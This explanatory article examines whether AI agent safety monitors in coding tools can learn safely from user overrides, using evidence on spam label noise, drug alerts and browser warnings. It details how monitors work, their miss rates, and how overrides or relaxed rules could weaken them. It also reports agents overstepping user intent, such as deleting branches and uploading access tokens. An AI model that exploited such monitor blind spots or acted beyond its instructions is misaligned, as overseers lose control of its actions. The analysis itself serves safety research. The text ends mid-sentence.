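# Can AI agent safety monitors learn safely from user overrides and false positive reports?

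## How agent monitors work and where user overrides enter

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or send data to other machines, sometimes for hours without a person watching. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so developers have begun to put a monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor is a separate model or classifier that checks each proposed action and allows or blocks it.

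A monitor can block a harmless action, which is a false positive, or allow a dangerous one, which is a miss, or false negative. Users notice false positives because their work stops, and many products let them contest the block. An override is a user's decision to let an action go ahead after the monitor has blocked it. A false positive report is a user's statement to the operator that a block was a mistake, whether or not the action then ran. Both differ from an approval, which is a user's yes to a routine permission prompt when no monitor has flagged the action.

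Each override or report gives the developer a record of an action and someone's opinion that it was safe. Once the developer marks the record "safe", it becomes a labeled example that engineers can use to train and test classifiers. Email spam filters and payment fraud systems have learned from such labels for two decades. The idea is newer for agent monitors, but two widely used coding tools show where the labels would come from.

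### Claude Code's auto mode

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Users accept 93% of those prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier answers in the user's place. It has to stop actions like those in Anthropic's internal incident log, where agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a compute cluster, and attempted changes to a live production database. In each case, the agent was working on the user's task but went further than the user had intended. Anthropic calls this overeager behavior and tuned the classifier to catch it, along with honest mistakes about how far an action's effects will reach.

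Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers, and most never reach the classifier. The first tier allows a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, along with any command pattern the user has chosen to always allow. Claude Code suspends the broadest of these patterns, which would allow arbitrary code to run, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would bypass the classifier. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder, which also run unchecked because the user can review them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, the launch of helper agents, and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

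At launch the classifier was a general Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, prompted with more than twenty rules on what to block, a short list of exceptions and a description of what the user trusts. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also removes tool output, which might contain hostile text from a web page.

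The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. Whatever it flags goes to a second stage, which takes the same input but reasons through the case before deciding. An action is stopped only if both stages object, so the second stage can remove blocks but never add any. Anthropic measured the effect on three sets of actions:

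| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real overeager actions) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On 10,000 harmless calls, the second stage cuts wrong blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% miss rate is the key figure, but it is based on only about nine misses among 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from roughly 9% to 30%.

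In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as consent to a similar action later in the session. Past approvals can therefore mislead this monitor even before anyone trains it on them.

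After a block, the agent is told to look for a safer route and not to work around the refusal. If it is blocked three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the system escalates to the human. A false positive therefore usually leads to one retry and needs no human attention.

These percentages describe the system of March 2026, and Anthropic has since changed much of it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default and also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent loads too. In most sessions, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, it scores actions on an internal severity scale, and the only explanation the user gets is the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". A user who overrides such a block may therefore not know why the classifier blocked the action.

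Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer error rates. The safety firm Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and after Anthropic hardened it, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate study with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands. Neither number replaces the 17%, since both come from dangers constructed for testing. Auto mode has been the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions since Claude Code version 2.1.283, so a change to the classifier now affects many people who never chose to use it.

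### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands inside a sandbox, a set of limits on file and network access that the software enforces. By default, the agent can read files, edit within a designated folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. It must ask permission to exceed these limits. Until April 2026, users either answered each request or chose Full Access, which removes the sandbox's limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, in which a separate Codex agent grades the requests.

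In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 reached the boundary, and each would have interrupted someone in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue; after the other three, it stopped and asked the user. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the denials were correct, so they can't all be assumed to be false positives.

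In synthetic tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection (instructions hidden in content the agent reads) in tests of remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside servers. Its miss rate of just under 10% on overeager actions is not comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions, and Anthropic's own classifier missed real overeager actions three times as often as synthetic leaks. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

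The two monitors also receive different inputs. Both see the user's words, but Auto-review also sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, while auto mode discards them. This gives Auto-review more information to judge by, but also lets hostile content reach it.

OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August 2026, just after the firm Trajectory Labs had tested the previous one in an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of prompt injection attacks succeeded under the older Auto-review, compared with 19.03% in Full Access mode. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI's system is still built on the sandbox, which *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes as a set of filesystem and network limits that the user controls. OpenAI combines the sandbox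 with Auto-review to run its own persistent agents.

### Four things an override can change

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to publish a software build, and the agent tries to upload it to a cloud storage bucket. By default, auto mode trusts only the working folder and its configured repositories, so it treats the bucket as external and blocks the upload. The engineer knows the bucket belongs to the company and overrides the block. The effect of that override depends on where the product stores the decision.

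The override may apply only to this upload and leave the monitor unchanged. In Claude Code, the engineer can open a list of recently denied actions and mark the upload for a retry, or write in the next message that it is intended. Codex has a similar one-time option.

The engineer may instead write a standing allow rule. Claude Code resolves such permission rules before the classifier runs, so matching commands then run without the classifier seeing them. A rule for the upload tool that doesn't name the bucket would also allow an upload to a stranger's bucket. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive argument its author did not anticipate, and offers a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier, even if an allow rule matches it.

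The decision may instead be saved as text that the monitor reads later. Claude Code has a settings field where the engineer can describe trusted infrastructure in ordinary prose, including the bucket's name. The classifier still checks uploads, but it now takes that entry into account. If the field is still empty after auto mode has blocked several actions, Claude Code offers to draft entries from the project's files and from the hosts, buckets and command names in recent sessions. An entry normally applies to one developer, but an administrator can distribute it to a whole organisation. In both cases it is stored as text that somebody can read and delete.

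Finally, the monitor's developer may add the blocked upload to a dataset, labeled "safe", and use it to train the next version of the classifier or as a test case that the next version has to allow. The engineer's decision then changes what the monitor does for people at other companies, who have no entry in their own settings to remove. The record contains the command and perhaps the conversation, but it may not show who owns the bucket, which is the fact that made the upload safe. A classifier that learns from enough such records may come to allow similar uploads in general, including one in which another company's agent sends that company's source code to an outsider.

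Some monitors do not allow overrides. OpenAI runs one that reviews agents' reasoning and actions after the fact and can stop a conversation. It can flag legitimate activity, but developers using OpenAI's API have no general way to resume a conversation it has stopped, according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*.

### What developers have published about using overrides

Little has been published on how agent monitors use user overrides. Trębacz and colleagues list them among the signs of friction that OpenAI tracks in production, along with rejection rates, added delay and frequently flagged commands. They do not describe training the monitor on the cases behind these metrics. If anything, OpenAI's advice to customers points away from such training. When too many mundane actions need review, it tells them to "fix the boundary first" with narrow additions to the sandbox, rather than teach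 the reviewer to approve those actions.

Anthropic invites users to report false positives through a feedback command but does not describe what it then does with the reports. It already uses some user decisions to test the monitor. The 52 overeager actions behind the 17% figure came from sessions in which an employee denied an action or someone flagged it afterwards, and Anthropic plans to enlarge that collection. However, the denials came from the company's own staff, and Anthropic curated the set before using it, so this is quite different from using customers' overrides unfiltered.

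A monitor can also "learn" through changes to its written rules, without retraining the model's weights. Auto mode's classifier follows such rules, and Anthropic can change its behavior for everyone by editing them. For example, before version 2.1.203 the classifier blocked any direct push to a repository's default branch. From version 2.1.211, it allows routine pushes to any branch of the working repository except those that look like deployment targets. Anthropic has not attributed that change to overrides, but a developer who relaxed a rule in response to overrides would affect other users in the same way as one who used them for training.

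Apollo Research gives the plainest statement of intent to update a monitor based on its errors. It sells a monitor with a similar layered design, which uses fixed rules, then a cheap model, then a stronger one for doubtful cases. *Announcing Watcher Live* lists planned features that include automatically identifying the monitor's false positives and misses and using them to update it. The announcement does not specify whether overrides would be part of the evidence.

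### The case for learning from them

People work around safety measures that get in their way. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex users who tire of permission prompts switch to Full Access, write rules that allow every command beginning with "python", or approve commands they do not understand. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether.

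A monitor catches nothing once a user turns it off, so a small share of users doing so can cancel the benefit of a stricter setting. Anthropic's first stage alone misses 6.6% of real overeager actions, while the full pipeline misses 17%, but the first stage has a far higher rate of false positives. If those false positives drove more than about 11% of users to turn the monitor off, and those users faced the same dangers as everyone else, the first stage alone would let more harm through overall. The evidence from Codex and Gusto concerns permission prompts, not blocks by a monitor, so applying it to blocks is an inference. That inference is weaker where the agent recovers from a wrong block by itself, as both systems are built to let it do, but it seems reasonable for the blocks that do reach a person.

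Overrides also provide cheap, current data from real work, which developers are short of. Anthropic's test set is small because a case enters it only when an agent attempts something dangerous in a real session and someone captures and labels the attempt. Overrides accumulate without a labelling team and reflect the tools and tasks people are using that week. They can also point to knowledge the developer lacks. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. The user can often supply that context.

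When dangerous actions are rare, a user who disputes a block is also more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose one in every thousand actions reaching a monitor is dangerous, and the monitor has auto mode's published error rates. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. Even if users overrode every block without looking, five out of six of the resulting "safe" labels would be correct. The rest would teach the monitor to allow dangerous actions, and overrides supply no "dangerous" labels to correct this.

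## What an override shows about whether an action was safe

In the example of 10,000 actions, five out of six "safe" labels were correct even though users overrode every block without looking. The overrides added no information, because that figure came entirely from the monitor's error rates and the rarity of dangerous actions. Overrides are evidence of safety only if users override blocks on harmless actions at a higher rate than blocks on dangerous ones. That depends on what users mean by an override and how closely they check the action first.

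### Four meanings of the same click

A user may override a block because they wanted the action, even if it was unsafe. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete old rows from a production database, the monitor blocks the command, and the user overrides the block because the command is exactly what they asked for. The override confirms that the agent followed instructions, but the deletion may still be a disaster. When Anthropic graded real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, it scored the severity of the harm separately from how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

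The user may instead mean "I am entitled to allow this". An administrator who runs a server has the authority to let an agent switch off logging there. The action is still dangerous, because without logs nobody can reconstruct what an intruder later does on the server.

"This is harmless" is a claim about an action's consequences. The engineer who knew that a blocked upload was going to the company's own storage bucket was making this claim. It matches the label "safe", and a reviewer can check whether it is true by finding out who owns the bucket.

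Finally, the user may just want the prompt to go away. A developer who has been blocked several times in an afternoon may override the next block without reading it to finish a build, and that override is evidence only of impatience.

The product records the same click in all four cases, but only the claim of harmlessness is a safety label.

A user's consent makes some risky actions acceptable, such as letting an agent wipe the user's own scratch folder, because the loss falls on nobody else. But many blocked actions affect other people. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster. That job could have belonged to a colleague, whose work the user had no right to give up. In another case, an agent tried to post a script to a public code-sharing site to get help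 with debugging. An employee who overrides that block may publish code that the employer considers confidential, without the employer's consent.

Users can no longer make some of these decisions in auto mode. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who still wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. An organization can also add actions that its users cannot authorize.

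A user can sincerely judge an action harmless without considering the risk that caused the block. *Do you trust this website?*, a post on the GNOME project's blogs, describes how many people bypass certificate warnings because they trust the site they are visiting. A certificate only establishes that the browser has reached the real site and not an impostor, so trust in the real site is no reason to continue. A user who sees only "Blocked by classifier" can easily make the same mistake, vouching for a tool they know well when the classifier blocked the action because of where the tool was sending data.

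### What people approve when they are not warned

Anthropic's August 2026 study measured how closely people look at routine permission prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

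The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and the tester refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. That means both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. The testers caught only about 5% of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, so they were a poor backup for it.

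Testers also became less attentive during a session. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. They clearly can object when a question is worth their time. A plan is written in prose and comes at a natural stopping point, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work with a shell command. But people aren't necessarily better at spotting danger in plans, since they can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

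Bayes' rule converts the approval rates into a measure of evidence. To get the odds that a command is dangerous after the user responds, multiply the odds beforehand by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(response | dangerous) ÷ P(response | harmless)

The study gives the probabilities for dangerous commands. For harmless commands, the overall 97% approval rate is a reasonable estimate, because nearly all prompts in ordinary use are harmless.

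| User's response | Dangerous commands | Harmless commands | Odds of danger multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 86.4% | 97% | 0.89 |
| Refusal | 13.6% | 3% | 4.5 |

If 10 in every 10,000 commands are dangerous, about 9 in 10,000 of the commands that users approve are dangerous, compared with about 45 in 10,000 of those they refuse. An approval therefore barely lowers the probability of danger. Cutting the odds of danger tenfold would take about twenty independent approvals, and approvals are rarely independent because a command that misleads one user tends to mislead others.

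The result for approvals still holds when the inputs change. With the 93% acceptance rate that Anthropic reported in March 2026, the factor is 0.93. For users who have already seen 50 prompts, it is about 0.98, assuming they still approve 97% of harmless commands. The result for refusals is more sensitive to the inputs, since the March rate lowers its factor from 4.5 to 1.9.

Both calculations combine a staged test with data from ordinary use. The paid testers weren't risking their own code, which may have made them careless. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while an agent's real overeager actions often look like sensible steps and may be harder to catch. Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human review looking weak.

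Its data from real sessions suggest the same. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap.

All of this evidence concerns approvals rather than overrides. Someone who overrides a block has just learned that a monitor flagged the action, which may make them check it more carefully or only make them more eager to get past the block. People have long overridden explicit warnings in medicine, web browsers and security operations, but the findings from those fields have not been tested on agent monitors.

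### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospital software checks new prescriptions against the patient's record and warns of allergies, unsuitable doses and dangerous drug combinations. In many systems the prescriber must either change the order or override the alert, so the alert is much like an agent monitor's block. Researchers can then have pharmacists or physicians read the patient's chart and judge whether the override was appropriate. Their judgment is an adjudicated label, meaning a label from a qualified reviewer who examined the case independently of the person who made the decision.

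The share of overrides that reviewers judge appropriate varies widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. The range was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. A developer therefore couldn't correct for unreliable overrides by discounting them all by the same amount, and would need to know how reliable they are for each kind of warning.

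The low end includes alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 such alerts, and reviewers found only 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. If those 289 overrides had been labeled "safe", about 70% of those labels would have been wrong. An override was inappropriate if the prescriber took an unjustified risk, whether or not the patient came to harm. An agent monitor's labels are also meant to capture risk.

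People can still override alerts inappropriately when false alarms are few. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied primary care practices whose software had already been tuned to remove unimportant drug interaction alerts. They sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. Of these 496 overrides, 68% were appropriate. The figure might be higher among prescribers who override less often.

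Slight and colleagues also checked whether prescribers did what they had promised. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had selected "will monitor as recommended" as the reason, but the charts showed that prescribers did the monitoring in only 43 (36%). Similarly, an agent's user could override a block on a database change, intending to make a backup first. If the change is safe only with a backup, the override alone doesn't justify labeling it "safe".

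The nearest medical counterpart to a false positive report is an override for which the clinician selects the reason "Inaccurate warning". *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined this option in the intensive care units of one hospital. Clinicians used it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers examined the 93 that involved three important types of alert and agreed with the clinician in 61 cases, or 66%. The results by type were:

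| Type of alert | "Inaccurate warning" overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 48 | 40 |
| Dose | 30 | 21 |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |

The allergy reports were useful. Many concerned patients who had since taken the drug without trouble, and some exposed faulty matching, such as a seafood allergy recorded as an iodine allergy that then triggered an alert for a heart drug. The interaction reports were all wrong by the reviewers' standard, which counted an override as inappropriate if the drug combination put the patient at risk, however rarely harm occurred. The clinicians may have thought that close monitoring in intensive care made the risk acceptable. If so, they called the warnings inaccurate when they meant that the risk was acceptable. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise rate, but they show that explicit reports of mistaken warnings can be unreliable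 for a whole class of warnings.

A menu of reasons helps distinguish one kind of override from another only if people choose from it carefully. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analyzed all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at one Alabama hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of all the alerts and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default, because they expect the alert to be false.

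Prescribers may well be right about most of these alerts. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the same drug after the allergy was recorded, which suggests that they could tolerate it. Yet prescribers selected "Allergy information not correct" for only 0.4% of overrides. The patient's history was far more informative than the override or the stated reason. But as Masud and colleagues acknowledge, the history is not conclusive, because the earlier doses may also have followed automatic overrides.

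Most of this research examines only the alerts that clinicians overrode, but calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the alerts they followed. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewed both kinds in a Korean emergency department. According to the software's log, physicians had overridden 200 of the 382 sampled alerts and followed 182. Reviewers judged 7.0% of the overridden alerts and 7.7% of the followed alerts clinically relevant, so on these figures an override carried almost no information about whether an alert was relevant.

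The log undercounted overrides, however, because many physicians had deleted the order after the alert and then entered the same prescription again within 48 hours. Once Park and colleagues counted these cases as overrides, the total rose from 200 to 355. An agent monitor can miss overrides in the same way. If a user accepted a block and then typed the command into a terminal, the monitor's record would show that the user agreed with the block.

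Overrides look more informative in the corrected counts. Physicians overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts (54%) and 340 of the 354 irrelevant ones (96%). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.56 (54% / 96%), meaning an override nearly halved the odds that an alert was relevant.

That estimate probably makes the physicians look better than they were. An alert counted as relevant partly because it had helped the physician, which favors alerts that physicians followed. The estimate also rests on only 28 relevant alerts, and the reviewers' agreement with one another was only moderate. The software displayed its alerts without requiring a response, so some physicians may never have read them.

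In the example of 10,000 agent actions, the monitor blocked about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If agent users told correct warnings from false alarms as well as these physicians did, the share of wrong labels among their overrides would fall from about one in six to about one in ten.

### Browser warnings

In hospitals, most alerts are false alarms, so even careless overrides are often right. Browser warnings about malware and phishing are the opposite case. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, using data from people who had agreed to share statistics. They treated the false positive rate of the malware and phishing warnings as negligible. Certificate warnings, by contrast, often result from a badly configured server and not an attack. Users clicked through at these rates:

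| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which suggests that users don't dismiss every warning they see. But those warnings were nearly always correct, so labeling an overridden case "safe" would nearly always have been wrong. Labels taken from overrides can therefore be almost all wrong even when users rarely override, and mostly right even when they override often, as can happen in a hospital.

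Improving a monitor can make overrides less reliable as evidence that an action was safe, unless users notice the improvement and become more reluctant to override. As false positives become rarer, dangerous actions make up a larger share of the blocks, and so of the overrides. If half of a monitor's blocks were correct and users could tell correct blocks from false positives as well as the Korean physicians did, about 36% of the "safe" labels would be wrong, compared with 10% in the earlier example.

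The browser data suggest that users may be able to tell correct warnings from false alarms. People clicked through malware warnings about a third as often as certificate warnings in Chrome, and less than a quarter as often in Firefox. But the two warnings look different and describe different threats, so users may have been responding to the kind of warning without being able to tell a correct one from a false alarm of the same kind.

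Technical skill may not make users more cautious about overriding warnings. In Firefox, Linux users clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings and Windows users 8.9%, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. People running Chrome's experimental nightly version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the standard version. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be less averse to risk, though they did not measure skill directly and the pattern did not hold for every warning. This possibility matters for coding agents because many of their users are software developers.

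Familiarity can mislead people too. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi et al., 2014) analyzed nearly 3.9 million malware warnings in Chrome. Users ignored 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about new ones. In a separate survey experiment with 1,397 people, participants said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware and that the warning was probably a mistake. They did not seem to realize that attackers can compromise a reputable site. A developer might reason the same way about a software package that has worked for years, and override a block after an attacker has tampered with it.

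Habit alone does not explain these decisions. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had just heeded or ignored a real warning. Users gave many reasons, which varied with the context, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. Some overrides thus reflect a considered judgement, so it is worth asking the user for a reason at the time. The hospital evidence suggests asking for a fact that someone can verify, such as who owns the destination of an upload, rather than a choice from a menu.

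### Security analysts

Security analysts seem like a good comparison for agent users because they are technical professionals who sort real attacks from false alarms all day. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), network intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95%, and earlier research shows that people perform worse when alarms are mostly false and real events are rare. An analyst's verdict can also affect later alerts, because security teams add exclusions to their detection rules to silence false positives. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines how those exclusions accumulate.

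There is much less evidence on how often analysts close a real alert by mistake. *Cry Wolf* notes that few quantitative experiments have measured analysts' performance, and offers a test platform and a set of real alarms, both true and false, to make such experiments easier. In ordinary work the error is hard to count because an alert that an analyst has closed as false may never be checked again.

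*SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks into the stream of alerts at a security operations center and checking whether the analysts identify and investigate them correctly. Since the researchers know which attacks they planted, they do not have to rely on the analysts' own verdicts. Anthropic's swapped permission prompts work on the same principle.

An operator could use this method to measure overrides of an agent monitor. The operator would plant a dangerous command that could never run, show some users that the monitor had blocked it, and measure what share of them tried to override the block. The operator would also measure the override rate for blocked actions that independent reviewers had judged harmless. Dividing the first rate by the second would give the likelihood ratio for that monitor's users. With a large enough sample, the operator could calculate the ratio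 separately for each kind of action.

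## What wrong labels do to a filter: evidence from email spam

A classifier trained on user decisions learns to predict how users will label an action. If users often mislabel dangerous actions, its predictions can be far from the true chance of danger. Researchers call these wrong labels "label noise". Much of the evidence on how real users' mistakes affect a filter comes from email spam. Nobody has yet shown how far the spam findings hold for agent monitors, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any classifier.

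### How wrong labels shift the filter's estimates

Let p be the true chance that an action is dangerous. Suppose users label a share a of dangerous actions "safe" and a share b of harmless actions "dangerous". An action can then get the label "dangerous" in two ways. Either it is dangerous and the user labels it correctly, which has probability (1 − a)p, or it is harmless and the user gets it wrong, which has probability b(1 − p). Adding the two gives:

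chance of a "dangerous" label = (1 − a − b)p + b

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general version of this formula. Given enough data, a well-fitted classifier will estimate this quantity rather than p.

For coding agents, paid testers approved 86.4% of planted dangerous commands, and users reject about 3% of ordinary prompts, which gives a = 0.864 and b = 0.03. With those values, a certainly harmless action is labeled "dangerous" 3% of the time, and a certainly dangerous one only 13.6% of the time. A filter that learns from these labels and blocks only when its estimate exceeds 50% will never block anything. More labels of the same kind won't help, because the filter's estimates already match these rates.

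Overrides may be more informative than approvals, but probably not enough to bring the filter's estimate up to the threshold. The Korean emergency physicians overrode 54% of relevant drug alerts and followed 4% of irrelevant ones. At those rates, users would label a certainly dangerous action "dangerous" 46% of the time, which is still below the threshold. A developer who trained on overrides alone would do even worse, because every label would be "safe", so the filter's estimate would be zero for every action.

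The labels can still be useful for ranking. If a and b are the same for every action and add up to less than 1, the chance of a "dangerous" label rises linearly with p, so a more dangerous action always gets a higher estimate. As *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) explains, the best classifier for the noisy labels then differs from the best one for clean labels only in its threshold. If a and b add up to 1, the chance of a "dangerous" label doesn't depend on p, so the labels carry no information.

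A developer who knows a and b can therefore correct the estimates by running the formula backwards:

p = (estimate − b) ÷ (1 − a − b)

With the approval figures, an estimate of 8.3% corresponds to a true chance of 50%, so the developer could set the threshold at 8.3%. However, the correction divides by 0.106, which multiplies any error in the estimate by more than nine. The correction is also sensitive to the assumed rates. To block every action with at least a 10% chance of danger, the developer would set the threshold at about 4.1%. If users rejected 7% of harmless commands, as the acceptance rate from March 2026 implies, the estimate for even a certainly harmless action would exceed that threshold, and the monitor would block everything.

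*Learning from noisy binary labels* (Menon, 2016) describes a way to estimate both rates from the noisy labels alone. If some cases are certainly harmless and others certainly dangerous, the lowest estimated probability of a "dangerous" label equals b and the highest equals 1 − a. Single extreme values are unreliable, so one suggestion is to use the 1st and 99th percentiles instead. That would fail for a monitor where one action in a thousand is dangerous, because the 99th percentile would fall among the harmless actions. Planting dangerous commands and having reviewers judge a sample of blocks would measure the rates more directly.

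### When the errors follow a pattern

The correction assumes that users are equally likely to misjudge every dangerous action, which is unrealistic. The reliability of doctors' overrides varied with the kind of drug alert, and *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* shows that labeling errors in email can also depend heavily on a message's content.

Suppose users let through 95% of dangerous uploads because they know the upload tool well, but only 50% of dangerous deletions, and wrongly reject 3% of harmless actions of either kind. An upload that is certain to be dangerous then gets the label "dangerous" 5% of the time, while a deletion with a 10% chance of being dangerous gets it 7.7% of the time. The filter wrongly ranks the deletion as more dangerous than the upload, and no single threshold can fix that. The correction also fails unless the developer knows the error rates for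 uploads and deletions separately.

The ranking can still be correct when errors cluster on hard cases. Menon and colleagues prove that it is preserved if both kinds of error become rarer as the truth becomes more certain, and if the difference a − b does not grow as cases become more dangerous. They tested a similar pattern on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels more often for images near the line dividing the two digits. With 16% of the labels flipped, a linear classifier still identified 98.7% of the test images correctly. With 39% flipped, it identified 83%.

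Unlike a blurred digit, which is hard for anyone to label, an agent's action may be hard to label only for the user. If an agent deletes a colleague's job on a shared cluster, the user may think it is routine cleanup, but a reviewer who checks who owns the job can see that the deletion is dangerous. If users mislabel many such actions, their errors are common among clearly dangerous cases, and the proof no longer applies.

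Menon and colleagues also show that a 50% threshold can remain correct when error rates vary from case to case, provided that users err equally often in both directions on any given case, and less than half the time. The approval figures meet neither condition. The result also holds only at 50%. Any other threshold requires knowing the error rate for each case, and a developer who considers a miss worse than a false positive will want to block at a lower probability.

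### How people mislabel email

The most useful public data on users' labeling mistakes come from a website called SpamOrHam ("ham" is legitimate mail). The organizers of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests of search and filtering software, had carefully labeled 92,189 messages. Most of the legitimate ones came from the investigation of the energy company Enron. From April 2006, members of the public viewed these messages on SpamOrHam and voted "spam", "ham" or "not sure".

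Graham-Cumming (2006), in *SpamOrHam*, reported early results from the site, where several voters called a genuine US Airways marketing email spam and many thought a fraudulent PayPal message was real. Voters also found some mistakes in the TREC labels. Graham-Cumming warned that a filter that learns from such feedback could perform worse than one that gets none. For example, users who retrieve phishing messages from quarantine, the email counterpart of an override, might teach the filter to deliver more of them.

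Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, analyzed 80,476 of the messages that had at least two votes. A randomly chosen vote disagreed with the TREC label 6.9% of the time, and two votes on the same message disagreed with each other 10% of the time. If voters err independently, a 10% disagreement rate means that each vote is wrong about 5% of the time. A monitor's developer could estimate how often users make careless mistakes the same way, by asking two people about the same blocked action. This method would not detect mistakes that users share, because two people who fall for the same phishing message agree with each other.

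Other studies found similar error rates. Cormack and Kołcz cite rates of 3% to 7% when researchers ask people to classify mail. They expect labels from a "report spam" button to be worse, since such systems count every unreported message as legitimate. In *Going Mini*, Sculley and Cormack paid workers one cent per message to label two other collections. In one, 5% of the labels were wrong, and in the other, 16%.

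Users sometimes label email differently without anyone making a mistake, because some messages could reasonably be considered either spam or legitimate. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) studied these messages and found that the most reliable way to detect them was to look for email campaigns in which users had labeled the messages differently. Blocked agent actions probably include similar cases, such as uploading to a bucket that one company trusts and another does not.

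SpamOrHam voters also erred mostly in the opposite direction from users of coding agents. By Cormack and Kołcz's counts, they labeled 10.5% of legitimate mail "spam" but only 4.2% of spam "ham". Treating spam as the dangerous class allows a comparison with the earlier figures:

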